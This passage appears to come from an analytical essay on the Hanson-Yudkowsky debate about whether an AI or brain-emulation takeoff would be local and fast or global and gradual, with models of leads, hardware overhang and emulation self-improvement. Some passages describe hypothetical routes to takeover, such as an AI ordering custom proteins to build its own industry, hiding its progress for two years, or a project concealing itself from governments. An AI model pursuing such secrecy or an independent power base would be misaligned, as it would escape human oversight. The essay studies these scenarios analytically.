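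Hanson did not dispute this history. He pointed out that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so the changes that made human brains special could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the inventors' advantage over others. This seems right, and it makes the two takeovers weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than they first appear, because in both cases the losers could not copy the winner. Anyone applying them to AI has to show that rival projects would be more like separate species than like competing firms.

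### Whether AIs could share what they learn

Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that AI projects would find it hard to trade what their AIs had learned. He observed that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought learned knowledge for it ready-made. A chess programmer could get a database of games, but the program had to do its own learning from them. Even two copies of the same AI that looked at the same apple would form their own concepts of it, and they would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. Exchange would be much harder between AIs with different designs, for improvements in code as well as for knowledge. General insights would be easier to trade, but only between AIs that already understood AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to start before there were many of those.

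Hanson answered that almost every technology begins in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few. Steam-powered cars and mail in pneumatic tubes, for example, once seemed serious options. Research prototypes are incompatible because researchers get more credit for papers than for systems that work together, while companies with customers try much harder to follow standards. People who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can build on one another's work.

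Both descriptions could be correct at different times. If AI developers settle on common designs before any system can strongly improve itself, the leaks and shared standards Hanson describes will keep the leading projects close together, but standards adopted after that point will come too late. Yudkowsky's argument covers only the transfer of parts from one design to another. A rival who steals or buys the entire program does not have to adapt parts to a different design, and a rival who hires one of the project's programmers may learn enough to build something similar.

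Yudkowsky also argued that AIs could share everything with one another and still leave people behind, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. This is a serious worry about who benefits from a takeoff, but it could come true even if no single project won.

### Architecture and content

Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how much an AI's ability depends on its architecture and how much on its content. He used "architecture" for a system's most important features, which are also the hardest to change separately, and "content" for the many small features that developers can add one at a time. If ability comes mainly from content, and many developers use similar architectures and share what they add, the whole AI industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

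Hanson used Cyc, Lenat's store of hand-entered facts, as his example. He admitted that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, but he thought its size and integration were spectacular. If knowing a lot was as important as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents, even if they had to translate them into another form.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He wrote that intelligence was about being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He expected a well-designed AI to need so little information that a few programmers could teach it at first, and a large pool of electronic data would be enough later. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and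 the right mathematical architecture would be enough. He argued that even a baby inherits a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that its parents then direct its attention to useful ones.

Cyc is an odd example for Hanson's purpose. It illustrates well how much a system may need to know, but one organisation built it and kept most of it private. If it had worked, its owner would have had something no rival could quickly reproduce. That would have been closer to UberTool than to a community of projects sharing content. Content keeps projects at a similar level only if they can all get it, either because developers share it or because it is already public. If an AI can learn quickly from public material, a single project does not need the community.

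Hanson's 2010 comparison of minds with cities, which improve through countless details, avoids this problem. He also used it to show that a strong feedback loop need not produce a runaway leader. Any improvement to a city attracts more people, which makes other improvements more worthwhile. New York has gained enormously from this loop. By Hanson's figures, its land in 2002 was worth more than a quarter of all the land in the developed world. Yet it has not outgrown the rest of the world, and nobody expects it to. However, cities have to trade for food, energy and nearly everything else, and they take decades to rebuild. The comparison is therefore good evidence about large systems that depend on others, but weaker evidence about software that might not.

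A single AI could win through better architecture only by finding one large insight after another. Hanson imagined twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so giving it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he said was nowhere near enough. By his estimate, to go from unimportant to taking over the world, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty powers of ten, or over sixty doublings. Sixty doublings in a week would mean one every 2.8 hours.

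Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected it to take years to push an AI to the critical point. After that, he thought an improvement of two to six powers of ten would be enough to let it develop advanced nanotechnology, and more growth would follow. Six powers of ten is a factor of a million, which is what Hanson's twenty insights would supply. The example therefore supports Hanson less than he thought, if nanotechnology would be as decisive as Yudkowsky believed. Neither man had evidence that there were twenty such insights to find. Hanson said that in AI research he had mostly seen new arrangements of a few old architectural ideas.

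### Doing without suppliers

Hanson had long suspected futurists of overrating self-sufficiency. In a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted during the debate, he argued that people still imagine their future home as something like the small, independent tribe in which humans evolved. They picture space colonies that make everything they need, although nobody is in a hurry to build such a colony under the sea or in Antarctica, where it would be easier. He saw the idea of a local takeoff as another example. He argued that a small group could take over the world through one technology only if progress in that technology depended on nothing outside the group. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, he wrote, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

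Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to explain how this could change, specifically the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that build products molecule by molecule. A nanofactory of this kind could make its own solar cells and spare parts, and also more nanofactories. Someone who took one back to 1950 with a library of designs could perhaps conquer the world, whereas a modern computer would not be enough, because making more computers requires a chain of other factories. According to one calculation Yudkowsky cited, some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, so even a week's lead might seem decisive.

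He then gave several reasons why it might not be. Even with a machine that could copy itself, weapons and the means of governing people would still take a great deal of design work. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A machine might make a quarter of its own parts, then half, then 99 percent, but still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had a machine that could copy itself completely, others might have something nearly as good. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop this smoothly, mainly because designing and debugging would remain hard after manufacturing had become easy.

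He concluded that races become less stable as competitors depend less on suppliers. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 percent gets a short news report, and the battery may never reach production. If every country could rebuild its equipment at once, the same result might start a military crisis. If the improvement also sped up research, as faster hardware would for a project run by brain emulations, it could lead to further improvements before anyone else caught up.

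Hanson replied that there was no general trend towards local production. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few giant computers, because these did calculations more cheaply. Buyers chose personal computers anyway, to avoid the trouble of sharing, and by 2008 computing was moving back to central machines. Factories face similar trade-offs. In bulk processing, output grows with the volume of the equipment while its cost grows roughly with the surface area, so eight times the output costs only about four times as much. This favours large plants, but transport costs and the demand for variety can outweigh the advantage. Hanson also did not think it obvious that anyone could fully automate manufacturing without already having full AI.

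Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most sharply about the first step. Yudkowsky thought an AI could order custom proteins by mail and use them to start building its own industry, since living cells already contain general-purpose molecular factories. Hanson pointed out that this assumed a great deal of intelligence in a week-old machine whose only visible act was to order a few proteins. Yudkowsky's example shows how an AI far ahead of everyone else in science might do without suppliers, but not how it would get that far ahead while still depending on them.

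### What a three-month lead is worth

In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson wrote that the hardest thing to believe was the speed of Yudkowsky's takeoff, because it was so much shorter than the time by which one team usually leads another. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. If two projects grow at the same rate and one is ahead by a time *L*, its advantage is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. For a lead of three months:

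| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 percent |
| 1 year | 19 percent |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

The last two rows are also a problem for Hanson, because he expected the whole economy to double every week to a month. At that speed, an ordinary business lead would become enormous unless something kept competitors at a similar level.

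Leaks could keep one project from outrunning the rest of the world. If rivals can copy each advance after one week, the leader is never more than a week ahead, and even if its capabilities double every week, its advantage stays at a factor of two. But copying would have to speed up along with everything else. That might happen if machines do the copying, but not if a rival still needs three months to hire the leader's engineers.

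Dependence on others has a similar effect. Suppose that doublings take a month, but only 1 percent of a project's growth comes from its own discoveries and the rest comes from discoveries that reach everyone at the same time. A three-month lead then gives an advantage of about 2 percent instead of a factor of eight. A project that starts out the same size as each of a thousand rivals also has to get about ten doublings ahead to match them combined. That is a lead of ten months if doublings take a month, or ten weeks if they take a week.

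Yudkowsky's position therefore required large insights that one project could find in succession, rivals that were slow to copy them, and an AI that could soon do without suppliers. Hanson's required only that one of these conditions fail. Neither man broke his estimate down this way, but doing so makes the gap between them look smaller. If the conditions are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is 12.5 percent. The conditions are probably not independent, because an AI that could make great discoveries alone would also be better at hiding them and at replacing its suppliers. That makes an estimate below 1 percent hard to defend without near certainty that at least one condition fails.

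Yudkowsky eventually relaxed his claim about speed, writing that a takeoff of two years instead of one week would still be enough for his argument. Two years is a soft takeoff by duration, and it is close to the few years Hanson allowed for the whole economy to change over. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought staying secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

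The slower speed also reduces the value of a lead. If an AI becomes a million times as capable in two years, it doubles about every five weeks. A rival three months behind would be about one-sixth as capable, and the leader would have to be a year ahead of a thousand rivals to match them all together.

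## Shulman's model of brain emulations that improve themselves

Hanson's most detailed scenario is about brain emulations, which his estimate of less than 1 percent excluded. An emulation could do the job of the person whose brain it copied, and its owner could make as many copies as the hardware allowed. Carl Shulman argued that a project could use these workers to improve emulations, and that this could lead to a hard takeoff.

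Few people shared Hanson's expectation that emulations would come before other kinds of AI. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suspected that this view was as unusual among futurists and computer scientists as Yudkowsky's belief in a fast takeoff was among AI researchers. Hanson replied that most of the brain researchers he had met thought emulation was feasible within a century, but that almost nobody else had detailed opinions about its social effects.

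### What an emulation would require

In October 2008, a few weeks before the main exchange, the Future of Humanity Institute published a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008). It built on a 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson had attended. When Hanson announced the roadmap on Overcoming Bias, he described emulation as the most likely path to AI and the most likely trigger for the next jump in growth.

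The attraction of this route is that nobody has to understand how a brain produces intelligence. A project needs a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. It would have to do three things:

- **Scan** a preserved brain in thin slices. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.
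- **Interpret** the images, which means tracing every cell, finding the synapses and estimating how each one behaves.
- **Simulate** the result on a computer, together with a body and some surroundings.

All this assumes that there is a level of detail below which the finer events stop mattering. If there is no such level, emulation will not work. Most of the workshop's participants expected one of three levels to be enough, and the computing power needed differs enormously between them:

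| What the model includes | Calculations per second | Earliest year on a $1 million supercomputer | Earliest year on a $1 billion one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2008 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2022 |
| Chemistry inside the cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2033 |

These dates cover only the computing power needed to run an emulation at the speed of human thought. With ordinary computers, the $1 million dates are later, between 2042 and 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain at the electrical level is enough. They thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for automated scanning.

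### Hanson's scenario

"Emulations Go Foom" begins with the incentives for investors. The right to make an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But Hanson thought nobody would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1 percent chance of success, because investors could not tell it from the schemes of "smart-looking idiots". Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid.

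Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Money would then pour into its competitors. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would not have to start from scratch. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leading project would next have to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected the first several tenfold cost reductions to come easily. Some project would start selling its emulations once they cost well below the wages of some profession, even at the risk of more leaks. Regulators and customers might need months or years to accept the product, and the first project to get an emulation working might not be the first to sell one. The winner's shareholders could make trillions, and its home country might dominate the world about as much as Britain did after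 the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson's argument about machine labour led him to expect the fast growth to spread through the whole economy.

Yudkowsky doubted that the savings would be easy. He didn't see how anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and he thought anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The roadmap supports him. If a project could drop the cell chemistry and keep only the electrical states, it would need a thousandth of the computing power. If the firing of neurons turned out to be enough, it would save another factor of ten thousand. These savings end once the unnecessary detail is gone, which also fits Hanson's expectation that the easy gains would run out.

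Shulman's first comments were about leaks. He thought a project could keep secrets for months if it copied a few loyal experts into millions of workers who started out with the same aims. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight." He thought a profit-seeking project would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. Shulman later developed the idea in a paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

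### The equation

Shulman's guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts at the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on the project no longer depends on a supply of experts, because it can run more copies of its best people for as long as it can find computers. He described its progress with three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations.
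- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project therefore has *h* × *e* researchers, who add that many researcher-years to the stock each year. What they learn makes emulations more efficient, so *e* depends on *s*:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run. He wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific function *e*(*s*), and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, improvement would become extremely slow, while ten times more would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

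A commenter on Overcoming Bias could not follow this and asked for an explanation in equations. In the simplest case, *e* is proportional to *s*, so twice the knowledge allows twice as many researchers on the same machines. Suppose people have already done 10,000 researcher-years of work. If the project has enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers at first, they double the stock of knowledge in about seven years. By then there are 2,000 of them, and the next doubling also takes seven years. With enough hardware for a million at first, each doubling takes about two and a half days.

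The same function gives steady doubling with either amount of hardware, which contradicts Shulman's claim that each amount needs its own function. A change of units shows that this is true in general. Let *T* be the time the first emulated researchers would need to repeat all the research done so far, which is ten years for 1,000 of them and 3.65 days for a million. If time is measured in units of *T* and knowledge as a multiple of its starting value, *h* disappears from the equation and only the shape of *e*(*s*) remains. A project with a thousand times the hardware therefore goes through the same history a thousand times faster.

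The shape makes an enormous difference. This is how long it would take to make emulations a thousand times more efficient under three different assumptions:

| *e* grows in proportion to | Starting with 1,000 researchers | Starting with 1,000,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of *s* | 20,000 years | 20 years |
| *s* | 69 years | 25 days |
| *s* to the power 1.5 | 18 years | 6.6 days |

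In the first row, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last, however much hardware is added, so even a million emulated researchers would produce a soft takeoff. In the other two rows, extra hardware shortens the process from decades to weeks or days. Shulman was therefore right that hardware could decide whether a takeoff is hard, if "hard" refers to duration, but hardware can't make a process accelerate when it is running out of improvements.

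If the efficiency of emulations has a ceiling, more hardware only gets the project there sooner. Shulman raised a possible way around this when he asked Hanson whether someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a person, would really be unable to write a superhuman AI within a month. Emulated researchers who had run out of ways to improve emulation could switch to another kind of AI. Hanson's estimate treated the two routes as separate, and this possibility is a good reason not to. However, the argument then depends on how difficult AI is to build rather than on how efficient emulations can become, and Shulman had no more evidence about that difficulty than anyone else.

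### Adding the human researchers

Shulman also described his claim in words, and there it makes more sense. With little hardware, he wrote, each software improvement adds only a little to the project's total research power, and diminishing returns may swallow the gain. With a lot of hardware, the feedback takes over. His equation does not have this property, because a 10 percent improvement in *e* always increases its research force by 10 percent. But the equation leaves out the people. By his own account thousands of human researchers would still be making substantial progress at the time. If they supply a steady *R* researcher-years each year, the equation becomes:

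d*s*/d*t* = *R* + *h* · *e*(*s*)

Now the amount of hardware does matter. In the favourable case from the table, a 1 percent increase in knowledge makes emulations 1.5 percent more efficient. If 2,000 emulations work beside 5,000 human researchers, that increase raises total research effort by only about 0.4 percent. Effort grows more slowly than the stock of knowledge, so each doubling of the stock takes longer than the last. With ten times the hardware, there are 20,000 emulations, total effort rises by 1.2 percent, and each doubling takes less time than the last. A tenfold increase in hardware is therefore enough to cause the change from crawl to explosion that Shulman described.

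Extra hardware is also less decisive than it looks, because it brings the crossover forward by only about two years. The project with 2,000 emulations keeps learning and its emulations keep getting cheaper, so after about two years it has 10,000, the number at which the doublings start to shorten. If *e* grows only with the square root of *s*, emulations still come to do most of the research, but the doublings never get shorter.

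Two years is twice the lead that Hanson allowed the best project. Even in this weaker form, Shulman's argument would therefore seriously challenge Hanson's scenario if only the leader could get the additional hardware.

Shulman thought the leading project could get the computing power it needed. He expected governments to take over any project they discovered, and a government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project could stay hidden and use an existing company to sell music, games and books made by its emulations. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and prove that it had emulations by producing long original texts faster than any person could write.

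He assumed too quickly that cheap emulations would mean millions of them. Even if one emulation costs less than a skilled engineer, a million would be expensive. If each needs $90,000 worth of computing a year, a million need $90 billion. In Miller's guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", computing is even scarcer at the start. A group with $300 million rents roughly $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for a thousand hours, and its emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. Emulated researchers would be useless at that price, and Miller expected everyone to see years in advance what cheaper hardware would bring.

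Much therefore depends on how many easy savings are left when an emulated engineer first becomes cheaper than a human one. Hanson's account suggests that people will have found most of them by then, since those savings are what made the emulation cheap. Shulman inferred the opposite from the same fall in cost, reasoning that if a few thousand people had just brought the cost down that far, they could hardly have run out of ideas. Neither could know how many savings would be left before anyone had built an emulation.

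### The argument about opportunity cost

Hanson replied that Shulman's post rested on "a basic economic confusion", but did not discuss the equation. A project that can make something for less than its selling price earns profits, he argued, but so do other successful businesses, and anyone with money can pay for research. Being good at making emulations does not necessarily make a project better than others at making cheaper ones.

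Yudkowsky pointed out that the researchers would themselves be emulations, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is what the owner of something could have earned by using it differently. Yudkowsky said he still did not see the connection. He thought the leader got its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from oneself were such an advantage, companies would merge into giant groups, but that conglomerates usually work better when broken up.

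Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and customers would pay $100,000 to rent one. A project that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $100,000 in rent, and a rival who rents the same engineer pays $100,000. By Hanson's reasoning, neither has an advantage.

This is correct if the project can rent out as many engineers as it likes at that price. But the only seller of cheap emulations would limit how many it rented out, because each additional one lowers the price of all the others. It would stop when renting out one more added no more revenue than the $20,000 it cost to run. An additional researcher for its own laboratory would then really cost it $20,000, while its rivals still paid $100,000. Standard economics therefore supports Yudkowsky's wholesale price as long as the monopoly lasts.

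Shulman answered that the leader might not rent out emulations at all. He argued that only the leader would know how to make a cost-effective emulation, so its research would achieve far more per dollar than anyone else's. Selling emulations early would give away the design, because nobody could rely on the law to protect it, and competition would then destroy the profits. Waiting would make the design more valuable. Yudkowsky added that many companies keep their source code private and sell what it produces.

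Other readers on Overcoming Bias thought that waiting could be expensive. One argued that if emulations could work in ten thousand businesses, a single company could not enter them all as quickly as existing firms could, so it would lose a great deal by not selling. It might also misjudge how close its competitors were. The same reader asked for a present-day example of a company withholding software that it could have sold for a fortune.

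Miller imagined a firm A with a cost-effective design and a firm B that would need lots of time and capital to develop one. A dollar would earn more at A than at B. But if investors expected B to be profitable in the long run, it could raise all the money it wanted, so A's larger income would give it no financial advantage. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected that A could outbid B for skilled people and computers, since their supply was small compared with the huge market for cheap mental labour. The reply was that A could not outbid a rival with unlimited credit.

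Shulman said Miller's argument worked only where contracts and property were secure. Investors had to believe they would be repaid, and a project had to be able to approach them without alerting a government that might seize it. The leader faced the same problem. It could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could force it to pay, so lenders would have to trust its honour.

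Miller was right that a lead in profits need not become a lead in funding. But in his example B also needs time, which capital markets can't supply. B can hire people, buy machines and catch up if improvement takes years, but its money may arrive too late if A's emulations double their knowledge every few days. The argument about capital markets therefore can't show how fast the takeoff would be, because it works only if the takeoff is slow enough.

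Hanson eventually complained that he could not win "a word war of attrition" with Shulman and challenged him to write a short summary of his main argument.

### Hardware waiting for software

Two years later Shulman returned to the question of hardware in a conference paper with Anders Sandberg, the roadmap's first author. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades, and so before 2060. Critics usually replied that fast computers do not write their own software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

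Sandberg (2010) summarized the answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computers they can afford are powerful enough. Little capacity will be left for more copies, and the explosion can at first go no faster than the hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, computers will have kept improving long after they became powerful enough, and whoever finds the last insight can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones. Yudkowsky had also described this hardware overhang in 2008. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, used the same argument as one of four reasons to expect a fast transition.

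In the 2008 equation, *h* starts out large if the software arrives late. According to the roadmap, the computing power that a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every 5.6 years. At that rate, if the software came seventeen years after the hardware was sufficient, a project could run a thousand copies of an emulation for the earlier price of running one.

Sandberg thought software was probably the bottleneck. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that important ideas must come one after another, and that 10,000 people could not achieve in one year what 1,000 achieve in ten. This is plausible, and it counts against Shulman's equation, which depends only on the total number of researcher-years and not on how many researchers share them. A million emulated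 researchers might need much longer than two and a half days to do 10,000 researcher-years' worth of useful work. Emulations could avoid part of the problem by running faster instead of in greater numbers, because much of their research would take place on computers.

Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth. It is easier than he suggested, for three reasons. Hardware might stop improving before the software is ready. The first successful program might be so inefficient that it needs all the computers available, however late it comes. And if AI improves through many partly useful systems rather than one final insight, people will already be using much of the spare hardware to run them. A hardware overhang does not make a takeoff local either, since anyone who obtains the software can rent the same computers.

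For emulations, the 2010 argument supports Hanson's scenario more than the one in Shulman's 2008 post. If computing power is the last obstacle, which the roadmap describes as likely, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and there will be too little hardware to run a million copies. Sandberg therefore suggested speeding up research on brain scanning, to get a gentler takeoff while hardware was still scarce. He recognised that this plan could fail if neuroscience took longer than expected, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and emulations would then have a hardware overhang too.

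## What other futurists, AI researchers and sceptics thought

Ray Kurzweil also expected cheap computing to make powerful AI possible, but he did not expect a sudden jump once the software was developed. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had introduced far more people to the idea of a singularity than anything Hanson or Yudkowsky had written.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) compares two pictures of the Singularity. One is a "wall", much like Vinge's event horizon. The other is a "surge", in which change becomes very fast but never infinite. Both men favoured the surge, and Kurzweil gave equations for it.

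Kurzweil started from two assumptions: the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give steady exponential growth. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doublings come closer together. He thought the record showed this, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. He called the result a double exponential. His assumptions lead to a double exponential, but the formula he printed grows more slowly.

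To date his predictions, Ray Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and by 2049 would buy the power of ten billion brains. He expected researchers to have worked out how the brain works by 2029, a machine to pass the Turing test that year, and the singularity to follow around 2045.

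Kurzweil expected a soft takeoff, with sixteen years between roughly human AI and the singularity. He thought people would spend those years joining their minds to the machines, so no separate group of AIs would leave them behind. He also expected the takeoff to be global. In a later essay, *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, he wrote that AI was already in a billion or two billion hands rather than one or two.

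Software is the weak point in Kurzweil's argument. By his own estimate, programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. At that rate it would grow about 23-fold from 2002 to 2029, while computing power that doubled every year would grow more than a hundred million-fold. Max More similarly objected that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. He had watched companies buy powerful software and fail to benefit because they did not reorganise their work around it. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster. More's best guess for the singularity was still the middle of the century, so he and Kurzweil disagreed more about the argument than about the date.

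*Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* objects that Kurzweil "finesses" the danger of runaway AI by assuming that people will model machines on human brains. According to the article, self-learning programs could arrive a decade or two earlier by another route, in which case merging with machines may come too late to slow anything down.

### Moravec's robots and equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on the retina. Its circuits detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of an image, ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

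Kurzweil's figure is 200 times higher than Moravec's. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) treats such estimates as consistent, because Moravec assumed that programs would reproduce the brain's functions at a higher level. The gap matters little to the forecasts, since yearly doublings would close it in less than eight years.

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that a typical PC of 2008 was about as powerful as a guppy's brain and would have to become 10,000 times faster to match a person. He thought this would take 20 or 30 years. Meanwhile, robots would pass through four generations, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, by 2040, a human. The mouse-like robots would learn from reward and punishment, and the monkey-like ones by rehearsing tasks in simulation. Sales of robots, beginning with better vacuum cleaners, would pay for the progress.

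Moravec expected robots to surpass people at everything once they had equalled them. Whole corporations would have no human employees or investors, and people would live like comfortable retirees. By 2050, robot scientists would have discovered most of existing scientific knowledge.

LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists Moravec, who is usually counted in the soft-takeoff camp, with Vinge and Kurzweil as people who thought a soft takeoff preferable. This doesn't show that he expected one, since Vinge considered a hard takeoff quite likely. Max More even used the name "Moravec's Singularity" for a scenario in which superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and outpaces humanity.

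In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the speed together quadruple computing power. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. But if computers produce the knowledge in proportion to their power, that power becomes infinite at a definite date.

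Moravec himself found the assumption too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Hal Finney objected in November 1999 that returns would diminish and that coordinating so many computers and people would get harder.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this model with the equation that tested Yudkowsky's keyhole argument above, d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵖ. He showed that ability reaches infinity in a finite time for any *p* above 1, but takes longer the closer *p* is to 1. When *p* is 1.1, ability reaches infinity at *t* = 10 and has grown about a thousandfold by *t* = 5. If the unit of time is long enough, even this curve describes a soft takeoff. Kurzweil concluded from his discussions with Moravec that the difference between a wall and a surge came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

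### Goertzel and Hall on what a takeoff needs

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI, was closer to Yudkowsky. In "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", a 2010 blog post, he accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but could not confidently estimate its probability. He thought it very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. According to a commenter on Treder's *Singing the Singularity* (2009), Goertzel also thought superhuman AI might emerge from the internet without anyone designing it.

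In Goertzel's scenario, people would have some warning because they could study a humanlike AI before it took off. They would have less chance to do this if general intelligence has a threshold, as Yudkowsky suggested.

J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, also believed in a threshold but put it higher. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he asked whether a mind could learn well enough to improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers called this the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program that had tried it, including Eurisko, had stopped making progress. Hall thought they were generalising from programs below the threshold.

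Hall's best example of an unlimited learner was the scientific community. One scientist may cling to a mistaken theory for life, but a community contains people with different biases, some of whom will turn out to be right. Hall suspected that an average person fell just short of the threshold for unlimited learning, and guessed that a research scientist needed an IQ of about 140. He therefore thought unlimited self-improvement would need a community of machines at that level, and he expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

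Hall could have given two answers to the objection that one machine scientist can be copied into a community overnight. In 2007 he thought a single human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so most powerful supercomputers, so at first there would be no hardware to spare for copies. Copies of one mind would also share its biases, so they would lack the advantage he saw in a community.

In the Foresight Institute's February 2009 essay *Singularity, part 3*, Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working to improve AI, and assumed that together they achieved progress at the rate of Moore's law. A single human-level AI working on itself would add one thirty-thousandth of that. He argued that it would do far better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary. It might learn to design chips, but Intel would be improving too, so buying would remain the better choice.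 This is Hanson's case against self-sufficiency applied to a single machine. Hall called most stories of an overnight takeoff "circular" because they seem to give the AI superhuman abilities at the start.

He then estimated the fastest growth he considered possible. In this scenario, all 30,000 researchers resign and use their salaries to rent computers for 30,000 AIs that do the same work. Hardware improves at the rate of Moore's law and software about as fast, so after ten years the AIs do the work of five billion people. Hall put the growth rate at about 300 percent a year, but his figures give a factor of 3.3 a year, which is growth of 233 percent, or a doubling about every seven months.

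But by Hall's own reasoning this is not an upper limit, because the rate of progress stays the same while the workforce grows about 170,000-fold. If software progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, as his estimate for the single AI assumes, the workforce would become infinite after about fourteen months. That figure is not believable either. The true rate depends on how quickly extra researchers stop helping, and Hall mentioned diminishing returns only as a reason to expect less than his maximum. In the comments, Yudkowsky only pointed readers to his exchange with Hanson and to his post on strong recursion.

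Hall forecast a milder change for the economy as a whole. The preceding essay from the Foresight Institute had proposed a shift to a doubling time of roughly one year. Hall expected this shift to take about a decade and to come between the 2020s and the 2040s.

### Tyler and the start of the clock

Tim Tyler, a British writer on machine intelligence, agreed with Hall's conclusion but not with most of his reasons. In a talk from about 2011, he noted that a small share of a superintelligent AI's income could still be an enormous research budget, and that a machine researcher could be cloned as soon as it was trained.

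Tyler mainly objected to the idea that a takeoff has a beginning. He thought the "seed" would be an existing company, with many people and machines that already improve one another. He asked whether, if Google built the first superhuman AI, its takeoff would have begun when the company was formed. By his count, Google had been improving itself for fifteen years. He thought the end of a takeoff was just as vague, because machines overtake people one task at a time and had long ago done so at chess and at factoring large numbers.

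This is a good objection to any definition that measures a takeoff in days without saying what marks its start and end. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's August 2001 definition, which is based on autonomy. His answer to the Engelbart example also applies to Google, whose tools don't change its employees' brains.

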